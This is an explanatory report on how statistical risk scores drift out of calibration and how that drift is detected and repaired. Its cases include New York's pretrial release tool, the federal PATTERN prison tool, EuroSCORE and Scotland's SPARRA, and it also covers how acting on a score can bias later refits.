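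The agency's advice had become hard to defend. It advised against release for nearly half of all defendants, yet four in five of those whom judges released anyway came to every hearing. The true risk of missing a hearing in the "not recommended" group was probably somewhat higher than 20%, because judges likely detained the people who worried them most. Judges released 65.4% of people without bail at arraignment, almost twice the share the agency recommended. The agency also recommended release for 41.1% of white defendants and 31.7% of Black defendants, a slightly wider gap than in the judges' own release decisions at arraignment.

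The analysis includes no AUC from 2003 to compare with 0.67, so it can't show how much the scheme had deteriorated since then. The scheme may never have ranked people much better. Some questions had probably become less useful, since having a working phone distinguishes fewer people once almost everyone has one.

Peterson (2020), writing for the agency, explains that the agency wanted to improve accuracy by using recent data that reflected changes in the city and its justice system. The mayor's office supported the work. No court or legislature forced the change, and New York State passed its bail reform only when the new tool was nearly finished.

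Even a new score starts with old data, as the replacement shows. The researchers fitted it to arrests from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on arrests from 2014. They left out 2015 because they could track those cases for only six months after the end of the year, compared with 18 months for earlier ones. Tracking explains only part of the delay, since it ended in mid-2016 for the 2014 arrests and the tool went into use in November 2019, after two research teams had built it and consulted judges, lawyers and community groups.

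The law changed again before the launch. New York ordered that convictions for two marijuana offences be expunged. The researchers had counted these convictions when they fitted the formula, but the agency stopped counting them in practice, which changed its advice in fewer than 1% of cases.

### PATTERN and the yearly review

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Attorney General to review, validate and publish the federal prison system's risk assessment every year. PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, has one part that estimates the risk of any rearrest or return to federal prison within three years of release, and another that estimates the risk of arrest for a violent offence. Each part has separate points for men and women. The higher of a person's two results sets their overall risk level (minimum, low, medium or high).

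The cut-off between low and medium risk affects how long people stay in prison. For every 30 days, eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards earlier release or transfer, while those who remain at minimum or low risk earn 15, a difference of about six months over three years. *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that people at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the prison applies their credits.

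The Bureau of Prisons began scoring people with PATTERN in January 2020. Later that year, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside researchers to check it. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the published scoring rules contained three wrong sets of points and a wrong cut-off. For example, on the violence scale, a woman with the longest criminal record got 20 points instead of 10. Medium risk on that scale began at 20, so the misprint alone could move her out of the low band.

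The researchers also found errors in the data used to fit the formula. The developers had measured age and 11 other items at release, but prison staff score people at an assessment that may be much earlier. They had also counted starting a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme.

When the researchers corrected these errors and fitted the formula again, 37 of its 60 weights changed. Of the 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020, 14,170 would have moved to another risk level, and 5,478 of those would have crossed the line between low and medium. Slightly more of them would have moved down than up.

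The first published version of the review included a promise to reassess all 14,170 people. The Institute then revised the text because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights, and the bureau reassessed only the 1,745 people affected by the misprints. The corrected weights took effect in spring 2022, more than a year later. The Institute argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, since the pandemic had stopped most prison programmes.

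The review also postponed the revalidation that the law required, so the first full one came in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The new version, PATTERN 1.3, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. But the bureau's staff had been calculating scores by hand, and for more than 20% of people in custody, the recorded risk level did not match the level a computer calculated from the same records. In August 2021, the bureau began using software to calculate reassessments automatically.

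The mismatch limits the revalidations, which calculate scores afterwards from the bureau's data. They test the formula as written and would miss mistakes that staff made in using it. The bureau's practice also still differs from the written formula in places. For example, the bureau counts people on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as taking part, but the developers did not.

### PATTERN's newest results

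The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The tool's AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, slightly lower than at its launch. The launch figures came from an earlier version of the tool and from the miscoded data, so the fall is weak evidence of drift.

The review also reports how many people at each risk level had the outcome within three years.

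| Risk level | Men, any rearrest or return | Women, any rearrest or return | Men, violent arrest | Women, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

The rates rise with each risk level, which supports the ranking, but the risk a label represents varies widely by group and outcome. Nearly a third of men labelled low risk were rearrested or returned to prison, while about a fifth of women labelled high risk for violence were arrested for a violent offence.

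Drift is clearest in the results by race. The general tool increasingly overstated Black men's risk relative to that of white men with the same score. There was no significant difference among people released in 2014 and 2015, but the gap was 2% for 2016, 3% for 2017 and 6.6 percentage points for 2019. The Institute suggests that changes in arrest rates may have contributed. The violence scale instead understated Black men's relative risk, as they were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offence.

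The tool made its largest errors for Native American men, whose general risk it understated by 12.5 points relative to white men. Among men rated minimum or low on the general tool, 53% of Native Americans were rearrested or returned to prison, compared with 27% of all men.

Each review documented these gaps, but none led to new weights fitted to recent releases. The Justice Department did move the general tool's cut-offs in 2022 to reduce racial disparities. It also hopes to replace rearrest with reconviction as the outcome, which might reduce the bias but would also change what every score predicts. In September 2023, the bureau announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the reconviction data. GAO reported in January 2026 that it was too early to know whether the plan would work.

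GAO concluded that the department had validated PATTERN every year as required, but some of the reviews came out more than a year apart. They were published in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, and the 2024 review was still the newest when GAO reported 17 months later. That review covered people who had left prison before the bureau started using PATTERN. So six years after the launch, no published revalidation included anyone whom the bureau had scored with the tool before release. The three-year follow-up for the next group had ended in September 2023, so a lack of follow-up time does not explain why that group was missing.

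### What courts and legislatures require

Few other legal duties are as specific as the one in the First Step Act. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to rely on them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that risk tools need constant monitoring and new norms because populations change, and that nobody had yet completed a study validating COMPAS on people in Wisconsin.

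The ruling makes the judge responsible for taking the warning into account. It doesn't require the corrections department or the vendor to update anything, so reports could comply for years while the norms stayed the same. The department had examined the problem in its draft comparison of norm groups, which recommended adding local cases every year.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep the information it uses about prisoners accurate and up to date. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers scores from assessment tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, had challenged five tools, including Static-99, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. The Court found that the service had breached its duty, because it had known of these concerns since 2000 and kept using the tools without finding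 out whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

The court issued a declaration to that effect but did not order the service to stop using the tools, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. Its reasoning could also apply to drift, since a score that no longer matches current reoffending rates is hard to call up to date. But *Ewert* concerned a group on which developers had never properly tested the tools, and the judgment sets no interval for later checks.

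New York's bail reform requires pretrial tools to be "empirically validated and regularly revalidated", but it sets no interval. On its *Release Assessment* page, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency promises to validate its tool regularly and update it if needed. In a September study of how often judges follow the tool's advice, the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) described the tool as validated, but the study did not address whether the predicted appearance rates are still right. A 2019 California law, Senate Bill 36, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least once every three years.

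All these duties concern testing or warning. The transplant network's rule for grading donated kidneys is unusual because it requires a yearly change.

### Why the gaps lasted so long

Cost explains some of the delays, and it often comes from introducing a formula rather than fitting it. The Ministry of Justice in England and Wales had already built OGRS4 but lacked the resources to introduce it, and some British surgeries kept using QRISK2 while they waited for new software.

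Agencies may also keep an old score to compare results over time, although they can run two versions side by side, as the Ministry of Justice does with OGRS3 and OGRS4.

Vendor control explains less about why scores went so long without recalibration than the attention paid to COMPAS might suggest. In 2012 the maker of COMPAS was still using norms from 2004 and 2005, and an outside agency could not change the national norms. However, public bodies and groups of doctors left OGRS3, New York's release assessment and EuroSCORE unchanged for longer, although no vendor controlled them.

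Rare outcomes such as sexual reoffending make scores harder to test, but rarity does not seem to be the main obstacle to recalibration. If it were, the scores for common outcomes should have changed most often. Static-99R's developers have published new rates for sexual reoffending three times since 2009, while OGRS3 kept its 2002 formula even though nearly half of the people it covers reoffend. New York also had plenty of data, with hundreds of thousands of arrests.

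The explanation that outdated scores lack an owner fits more of the cases, but not all of them. EuroSCORE relies on volunteer hospitals and its third version is years late, while a company owns QRISK and updates it regularly. But New York's agency had its own research department, which built the 2003 scheme, checked it in 2007 and then kept it for another 12 years. The tools that changed most regularly had both an owner and a set date for revision.

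PATTERN has both, and the review required by its deadline exposed errors within a year of the launch. But responsibility is split. The National Institute of Justice checks the tool, the Attorney General approves changes, and the Bureau of Prisons does the scoring. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced an office to oversee its work under the First Step Act, including compliance with the law. The Bureau did not mention PATTERN in the announcement, and the Attorney General is still responsible for revalidating the tool. The Act also sets no level of error at which anyone must refit the formula, so the Justice Department can report larger errors in each review and still meet the requirement to check.

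## How is drift detected and repaired?

An agency can detect drift by comparing a score's predictions with actual outcomes, and it can often remove most of the error by changing one number, the intercept. But a reliable comparison can require thousands of cases, and outcomes such as reconviction may not be known for years. Recalibration can also do harm if the error came from faulty records or poor care.

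### Checks on calibration

The basic check is the ratio of observed to expected outcomes for everyone scored in a given period. Evaluators then repeat it within each risk band and within groups such as women or people without a full assessment. The calibration slope summarizes the comparison by band in one number, which falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

Checking many groups separately produces false alarms. If an agency runs 20 tests at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated score will fail one on average. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a single test that covers all the risk groups. A hospital fixes the groups in advance and keeps four running totals for each: observed outcomes, expected outcomes, the variance expected from chance, and the number of patients. In simulations with ten groups, the test raised a false alarm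 about 5% of the time, as intended. After 2,000 patients, it detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs. Because the totals accumulate from the day the model goes into use, a few months of poor calibration can be hidden by several years of good calibration. To track drift, a hospital has to restart the totals every month or quarter.

The AUC is poor at detecting drift because it depends only on the order of people's scores. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, for example, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American high-school students. The score used 14 factors, such as bullying, sleep and alcohol use, to identify students who reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then applied it unchanged to four later surveys.

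| Survey | AUC | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.860 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 0.856 | 0.92 |
| 2021 | 0.852 | 1.02 |
| 2023 | 0.860 | 0.90 |

The AUC was lowest in 2021, the year in which the predicted total was closest to the truth.

### How many cases, and how long?

Suppose a score predicts a rate of 2%, but the true rate has fallen to 1.4%. An agency needs about 3,900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. The usual formula for this is

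n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the predicted rate and p₁ the true one. The table applies it to three outcomes whose rates have each fallen by 30%.

| Predicted rate | True rate | Cases needed | Outcomes predicted among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 3,900 | 78 |
| 20% | 14% | 320 | 64 |
| 50% | 35% | 85 | 43 |

England and Wales could assemble a sample of 3,900 men with a sexual offence on record in about four months, since 5,921 such men started a community sentence or left prison in half a year. An American state that releases 300 such men a year would need 13 years. An agency would need about 78,000 people in total to test the score in a group that makes up 5% of its caseload.

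Waiting for the outcomes takes longer still. If a man enters the community in January 2026, his two-year follow-up ends in January 2028. If he commits a sexual offence in the last month and his case takes 769 days, the median in England and Wales in late 2022, the conviction comes in early 2030. By then the score is four years older, and the police, the courts and the caseload may have changed. A shorter follow-up gives an earlier warning, but a score can be accurate at one year but not at two. In heart surgery, deaths in hospital are known within weeks, so the main delay is in recording enough of them to detect drift.

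Very large samples have the opposite problem. Among the 77,870 people in the comparison for OGRS3, the English probation score, an overall gap of about 0.4 percentage points would be statistically significant but would hardly affect any decision. Ma and colleagues therefore advise agencies to decide in advance how much error they can accept, based on how they use the score. The Ministry of Justice's bands for small, moderate and large miscalibration are one way to do this.

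### Control charts and sliding windows

Yearly checks can miss a change for months. A control chart updates after every case and signals when the evidence of a change passes a set limit. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) generalises a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that Steiner and colleagues developed in 2000 for surgical outcomes. A CUSUM chart adds up small pieces of evidence that would mean little on their own.

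Suppose a hospital wants to know whether patients' odds of death have halved. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, halved odds would mean a risk of 11.1%. If the patient survives, a running total rises by 0.105, which is ln(88.9/80). If the patient dies, it falls by 0.588, because ln(11.1/20) is −0.588. The total can never go below zero. While the 20% prediction is right, deaths keep bringing the total back down. If the true risk is 11.1%, the total rises by an average of about 2.8 for every 100 such patients until it crosses a set limit. A lower limit catches a change sooner but causes more false alarms.

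Franck and colleagues' chart can also test for predictions that are too extreme, using only the predictions and the outcomes. An agency could therefore use it on a commercial score whose formula is secret. Their case study used a model that distinguishes pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals, so it did not involve the long waits for outcomes that slow down detecting drift in reoffending scores.

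A simpler method is a sliding window, in which an analyst recalculates the observed-to-expected ratio every month, say, using only the most recent cases. Choosing how far back to go is difficult. If a hospital does 1,000 heart operations a year with an average predicted risk of 3%, a three-month window would contain 250 operations and 7.5 expected deaths. Even if the score is perfect, chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 13 deaths, a ratio of 0.4 to 1.7. With 100 expected deaths, as in a national registry, the ratio would usually stay between about 0.8 and 1.2. This hospital would need a window of more than three years to get the same precision, and a window that long would respond slowly to a sudden change.

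### Watching the inputs

Monitoring a score's inputs does not require waiting for outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried this on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, using a 14-day window that moved forward each day, and raised an alarm when the two sets differed too much.

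The detection method found changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12 as these changes occurred. But it raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. It also found no overall difference between patients before and during the pandemic, although the moving window detected a change in April 2020, during the first lockdown.

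Input monitoring cannot show whether outcomes have changed, and it can suggest a change in the wrong direction. It would have done so when EuroSCORE's predictions for British patients rose while deaths fell. Similarly, in the student surveys, changes in answers between 2015 and 2017 raised the average predicted risk by 0.4 percentage points, but the share of students who reported an attempt fell by 1.2 points. A monitor that compared average CAN scores would have missed the fall in veterans' admissions and deaths, because the average prediction did not change.

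A change in the inputs can also be harmless, because an accurate score stays calibrated when only the mix of cases changes. An alarm about inputs therefore justifies examining the records and checking outcomes sooner than planned, but it does not by itself justify changing the formula.

### The repairs, from smallest to largest

Once a check on outcomes has confirmed an error, statisticians can choose from a range of repairs.

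| Repair | What changes | Can the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | The general level of risk | No |
| Refit the intercept and slope | The level and the spread of the predictions | No |
| Re-estimate weights | How much some or all risk factors count | Yes |
| Add or drop factors | Which facts the score uses | Yes |
| Rebuild | Potentially everything, including the method | Yes |
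| Update continuously | The weights, after each case or each month | Yes |

The smallest repair adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

Here p is the old prediction, p′ the new one, and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). The statistician fits this equation to recent cases and estimates only a.

EuroSCORE's averages give a rough estimate of a, the constant added to each patient's log-odds to correct the prediction. At the end of the British study, the mean predicted risk of death was 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. The log-odds are −2.50 for 7.6% and −3.55 for 2.8%, so a is about −1.05. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 1.05 gives −2.44, or a risk of about 8%.

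This is only an approximation, because the relationship between log-odds and probability is curved. Lowering every patient's log-odds by 1.05 does not turn an average of 7.6% into exactly 2.8%. Su and colleagues' records of British bypass patients allow a check on the size of the error. The old EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 6.16% for these patients, and 2.67% died. The averages give a shift of 0.87, but Su and colleagues estimated 0.99 from individual patients. A prediction of 20% would become 9.5% with the first shift and 8.5% with the second. In the national example too, the correct shift is probably somewhat larger than 1.05.

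If the predictions are also too extreme or too similar, the statistician estimates a second number, b:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

In the earlier example, with predictions of 10% and 30% and actual rates of 15% and 25%, adjusting the intercept alone would not fix the predictions because the predicted total is already right. Setting the intercept a to −0.70 and the slope b to 0.47 reproduces both actual rates. The same formula would change a prediction of 50% to 33%. As long as b is positive, the correction doesn't change how people are ranked.

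Re-estimating the weights can correct the ranking, as when PATTERN's researchers refitted the federal prison score. But every extra weight has to be estimated from the new cases, and estimates from a small sample may be badly wrong. Statisticians can limit the error by moving the new weights part of the way back towards the old ones. They can also combine existing scores. When Su and colleagues used recent data to combine the two versions of EuroSCORE, the newer one got a weight of 0.90 and the older one 0.18.

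Continuous updating adjusts the current weights as new cases arrive, while a "forgetting factor" reduces the influence of older cases. Su and colleagues updated their model monthly with a factor of 0.99, so data lost about 1% of their influence each month and kept about two-thirds after 38 months. They warn that it is unclear how to validate a model that keeps changing, and that doctors may not accept advice that changes from day to day.

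### Which repairs work best?

Su and colleagues compared these methods on 127,946 British patients who had bypass surgery between 2007 and 2012. They used the earlier two-thirds of the records to update the old EuroSCORE and the rest to test the results. A perfect score would have a calibration intercept of 0, and a negative intercept means predictions are too high.

| Repair to the old EuroSCORE | AUC | Calibration intercept |
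|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | −1.06 |
| Intercept | 0.819 | −0.07 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.819 | −0.06 |
| All weights | 0.829 | −0.03 |
| Monthly updating | 0.829 | −0.05 |

Changing the old score's intercept removed about 94% of the error in its general level of risk. Re-estimating all its weights raised its AUC by 0.01 to 0.828, the same as that of an unmodified EuroSCORE II. EuroSCORE II needed only a small change to its intercept, and more complex repairs improved its calibration little or no further.

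Those complex repairs were fitted to data from over 85,000 patients, which favoured them. Ma and colleagues tried the same kinds of repair with much smaller samples. With 250 students, of whom only about 19 to 27 had reported an attempt, refitting all the weights lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Changing only the intercept gave better results than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. The intercept repair brought the score close to perfect calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000.

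The results are also evidence against updating a score routinely. In 2021, when the old score was already accurate, small updates only added random error. A score fitted to the previous survey did not reliably do better than the one from 2015. The surveys recorded past attempts, so they cannot show how well the score predicts future ones, but this matters little for comparing ways to repair it.

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, fitted models to records of operations at one Manchester heart unit from 2009 to 2011 and tested them on records up to mid-2019. A continuously updated model ranked patients best, with a C-index of 0.778, but recalibrating an ordinary model every year kept the predicted risks about as accurate. The worst model assumed that the general level of risk would keep following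 its trend from the first three years in a straight line. It did worse than ignoring drift, with a C-index of 0.686 and predicted odds of death about twice as high as they should have been. The test included only 321 deaths, so the smaller differences between models are uncertain.

How often a model needs repair depends partly on the method used to build it, but the evidence does not favour one method in every setting. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used seven methods to build the kidney injury models from US veterans' hospitals mentioned earlier. The regression models overstated risk more as time passed, but the overstatement stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found a similar pattern for deaths within 30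 days, except that one form of regression that shrinks its weights drifted about as little as the random forest. In Dong and colleagues' study of British heart surgery, however, logistic regression kept its calibration best.

### Fixed dates or alarms?

An agency can update a score on a fixed schedule or wait for evidence that it needs updating. If it waits for evidence, it can check the score often without changing it often. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* describes a statistical test that selected between leaving a model alone and three kinds of update. In 24 quarterly checks, the test selected no update 12 times, a new intercept three times, a new intercept and slope four times, and a full refit five times. In six yearly checks, it selected no update only twice.

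Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies on 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018. One policy refitted the model every year. Another left the model alone, recalibrated it or refitted it, depending on how much the inputs had changed and how accurate the model still was. This selective policy cost about 73% less and kept performance steadier from year to year, with a modest loss in AUC.

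The estimated saving is probably too high. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that a refit costs five times as much as a recalibration, and they had already seen all nine years of results when they chose the levels of drift that would trigger an update. A real lender would have to set those levels in advance. The experiment also used one year's outcomes to adjust the model for the next, although many loans take longer than a year to default. Parole boards would face a worse version of the same problem.

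Many hospitals have no schedule for reviewing their risk scores and no system to alert them when a score drifts. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that prediction models in clinical use often had no plan for updating.

### Finding the cause before changing the score

Some statisticians worry about how easy it is to change a model's intercept. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated, without asking why. They imagine a model, built at Hospital A, that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. When it is tested at Hospital B, its predictions are wrong because pathologists there grade tumours differently. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, recalibrating the model there will make it worse for most other hospitals. If Hospital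 B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B, where the original would have become accurate.

Swaminathan and colleagues also cite a calculator for predicting prostate biopsy results that understated risk in later patients. One likely reason was that doctors had begun taking 12 tissue samples instead of six. Another was that the trial behind the calculator recorded family history for every man, while ordinary clinics tend to note it only when a close relative had an aggressive cancer. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in a clinic than it did in the trial, and should be given more weight there. A new intercept alone would not correct that weight, because it would raise the predictions for men with and without a family history alike.

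The wrong repair can make calibration worse. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes this point about medical scans. A simple recalibration often works if a disease has become rarer, but it may "drastically degrade" the predictions if the images look different because the hospital has bought a new scanner.

Faulty records can mislead evaluators in a similar way. Suppose 500 people with previous convictions have a 30% risk of rearrest and 500 without have a 10% risk, so a correct score predicts 200 rearrests. A software fault then deletes the convictions of 200 people. The score now predicts 160 rearrests, but 200 still occur. Raising the intercept corrects the total, but it overstates the risk for the 800 people whose records are accurate and still understates it for the 200 whose convictions were deleted.

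| Group | True risk | Risk after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people with convictions still on record | 30% | 36% |
| 200 people whose convictions were deleted | 30% | 13% |
| 500 people with no convictions | 10% | 13% |

Restoring the records would fix all three. If the fault affects the outcome data instead, for example because a court stops sending a fifth of its convictions to the database, recalibration would make the score understate everyone's risk.

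Recalibration can also hide poor care. Suppose an accurate national score predicts 40 deaths in a hospital's 1,000 operations, but 60 patients die, the extra 20 because the hospital is slow to treat infections. If the hospital recalibrates the score to its own results, the ratio of observed to expected deaths falls from 1.5 to 1 and the warning disappears. Patients still need to know their risk at that hospital, which averages 6%, so the hospital should give them the local figure and use the national score to judge its own performance.

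Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding the cause takes expertise and good data, which many hospitals lack, and that even a partial explanation can help. Patients and prisoners keep getting the wrong scores while they wait for a complete one. The timing and location of an error can narrow the search. A sudden jump on the day a new form came in suggests a change in recording, while a gradual fall across every hospital is more likely to reflect better treatment.

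A temporary correction can limit the harm while an agency looks for the cause of the drift. Su and colleagues note that the US Society of Thoracic Surgeons published a calibration factor for its heart surgery score every quarter, which would have offset some of the drift during the ten years between versions. If the agency then finds a fault in the records, it can drop a correction factor much more easily than undo a full rebuild.

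## Does acting on a score spoil the data needed to update it?

Acting on a score can spoil the data needed to update it, and the damage is greatest when the action works. If a high score brings help that lowers a person's risk, the records will show fewer bad outcomes among high scorers. A formula refitted to those records will then understate the risk for similar people who don't get help. Statisticians call this performative prediction. Closer supervision can instead raise the number of recorded offences by bringing more of them to light, and some decisions, such as detention, leave no outcome to record. The repairs in the previous section can't correct these problems by themselves, because they rely on the recorded outcomes being true.

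### A refit that undoes its own success

Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of emergency admission within a year without treatment, and a clinic's score for them is also 30%. The clinic treats everyone who scores 20% or more, and treatment halves the risk for that year. At the end of each year, a statistician refits the score to the latest records.

| Year | Score in use | Treated? | Admitted | Refitted score |
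|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15% | 15% |

The refitted score of 15% matches the admission rate exactly, so it would pass an ordinary calibration check at the end of the first year. It becomes wrong only when the clinic relies on it and stops the treatment.

The ranking can also become wrong. Suppose other patients have an 18% risk and have never qualified for treatment. After the first refit, they outrank the patients who now score 15% but would have a 30% risk without treatment. A clinic with a fixed number of places would then treat the 18% group and leave the higher-risk patients untreated.

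Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argued that the more effective a model and the treatment it guides are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. For example, if 1,000 people have a 30% risk and another 1,000 have a 10% risk, then without treatment 300 and 100 of them have the outcome, and the AUC is 0.66. If the clinic treats the first group and cuts its risk by two-thirds, each group has 100 outcomes. The AUC falls to 0.5 and the observed-to-expected ratio to 0.5. The score helped prevent 200 outcomes, but by both measures it now looks useless. For this reason, Lenert and colleagues wanted developers to build treatments into their models, and warned that refitting is not always the best response.

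### Three meanings of a predicted risk

Once staff can act on a score, "a 30% risk" could mean the risk without treatment, the risk under the care patients would get without the score, or the risk when staff use the score. For example, if 100 patients each have an untreated risk of 30% and treatment halves it, their average risk is 30% when no one is treated. It falls to 24% if doctors without the score treat 40 of them on their own judgement, and to 15% if doctors with the score treat all 100.

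| Meaning | Risk in the example | A decision that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no intervention | 30% | Whether to treat a patient |
| Risk under usual care, without the score | 24% | Whom to look at more closely than usual |
| Risk with the score in use | 15% | How many hospital beds to plan for |

A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to compare 30% with 15%. Starting from the usual-care figure of 24% would suggest that treating all 100 patients prevents 12 admissions, when it prevents 15. A patient who asks what to expect needs the risk under the care they will get. Similarly, a parole board needs the risk of reoffending under the supervision it plans to impose, which may differ from the risk under earlier parolees' supervision.

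Of the American heart equations described earlier, PREVENT came closer to estimating the risk under current care, while the older equations came closer to estimating the risk without a statin.

### What happens after many refits

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens if an agency keeps replacing its score with one fitted to the newest data. For people with the same recorded facts, let h(z) be the outcome rate when staff see a score of z. If every fit is perfect, each new score equals the rate that the last score produced:

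ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁)

Here ρ₀ is the risk before anyone used a score, and e counts the refits. The result assumes that a higher score always brings more intervention, that intervention lowers risk, and that both effects are smooth. The population, the causes of the outcome and the staff's response must stay the same. Each refit uses only the latest data, and each round involves new people or starts after earlier treatment has worn off.

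Under these assumptions, a higher score always produces a lower outcome rate, so exactly one score, z₀, equals the outcome rate it produces (h(z₀) = z₀). Successive scores alternate above and below z₀. If the slope of h stays between 0 and −1 over the range of the scores, they converge on z₀. If the slope at z₀ is steeper than −1, they eventually switch back and forth between two values, unless the first score equals z₀. No more complicated pattern is possible, because every second score moves steadily in one direction until it settles.

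The table shows two invented responses for people with an untreated risk of 30%. In the mild response, treatment cuts the risk by a percentage equal to twice the score, so a score of 30% brings a 60% cut. In the strong response, the cut is four times the score, up to 90%.

| Score | Mild response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% |
| After 1 refit | 12% | 3% |
| After 2 refits | 22.8% | 26.4% |
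| After 3 refits | 16.3% | 3% |
| After 4 refits | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| In the long run | 18.75% | Alternates between 3% and 26.4% |

The clinic with a strict cut-off is an extreme case, because its staff switch from no treatment to full treatment at a single score.

A score may stop changing after repeated refitting and still lead to poor decisions. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, repeated refitting might settle on a score of 30%. Doctors would then give milder treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is accurate, but the patient's risk is three times what it would be with full treatment.

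Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold in real agencies. Some treatments have permanent effects, and the underlying risk drifts while the score is being repeatedly refitted. Liley, Emerson and colleagues point out that when a score's predictions fail, an analyst may be unable to tell whether drift or treatment is the cause. Refitting the score treats all of the error as drift, even if treatment caused some of it.

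They also accept that refitting a score is safe if nobody acts on it, and suggest that hospitals can use EuroSCORE II this way, to inform patients without recommending for or against surgery. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, instead treat EuroSCORE II as a score that doctors may act on, in ways too complex to record. Chislett and Aslett's view seems more realistic for high-risk patients, since a surgeon who sees a high score may change the operation or decline to operate.

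### What Scotland did about SPARRA

Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), a national score in use since 2006. It estimates the chance of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. GPs can look up their patients' scores and decide what to do, such as offering closer follow-up.

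The agency fitted version 3 once, in 2012, and was still using the same weights in 2023. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Version 4 raised the AUC from 0.781 to 0.799. The 50,000 people with its highest scores included about 4,000 more who were later admitted or died than the 50,000 with the highest version 3 scores.

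However, GPs could see version 3's scores throughout those years. If they had successfully helped patients with a certain risk factor, that factor would look less dangerous in version 4's data than it was. Version 3 had less of this problem, because earlier versions covered under 30% of the population. Version 4 was better calibrated than version 3, but this doesn't show that it was free of the problem, because the developers measured calibration against outcomes from the same years, which already included the effects of anything GPs did in response to version 3's scores.

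The developers considered asking GPs to act on the old score first and then use the new one to judge the remaining risk. They thought this impractical and proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores, although this makes ranking and calibration slightly worse. If version 3 gives a patient 30% and version 4 gives 15% only because GPs have been helping such patients, the rule correctly shows 30%. But if hospitals and clinics have improved so much since 2012 that the patient's risk really has halved, the scores would also be 30% and 15%, and showing 30% would be wrong. The rule protects against underestimating risk, but it accepts some of the old score's overestimates and requires keeping the 2012 formula in use indefinitely.

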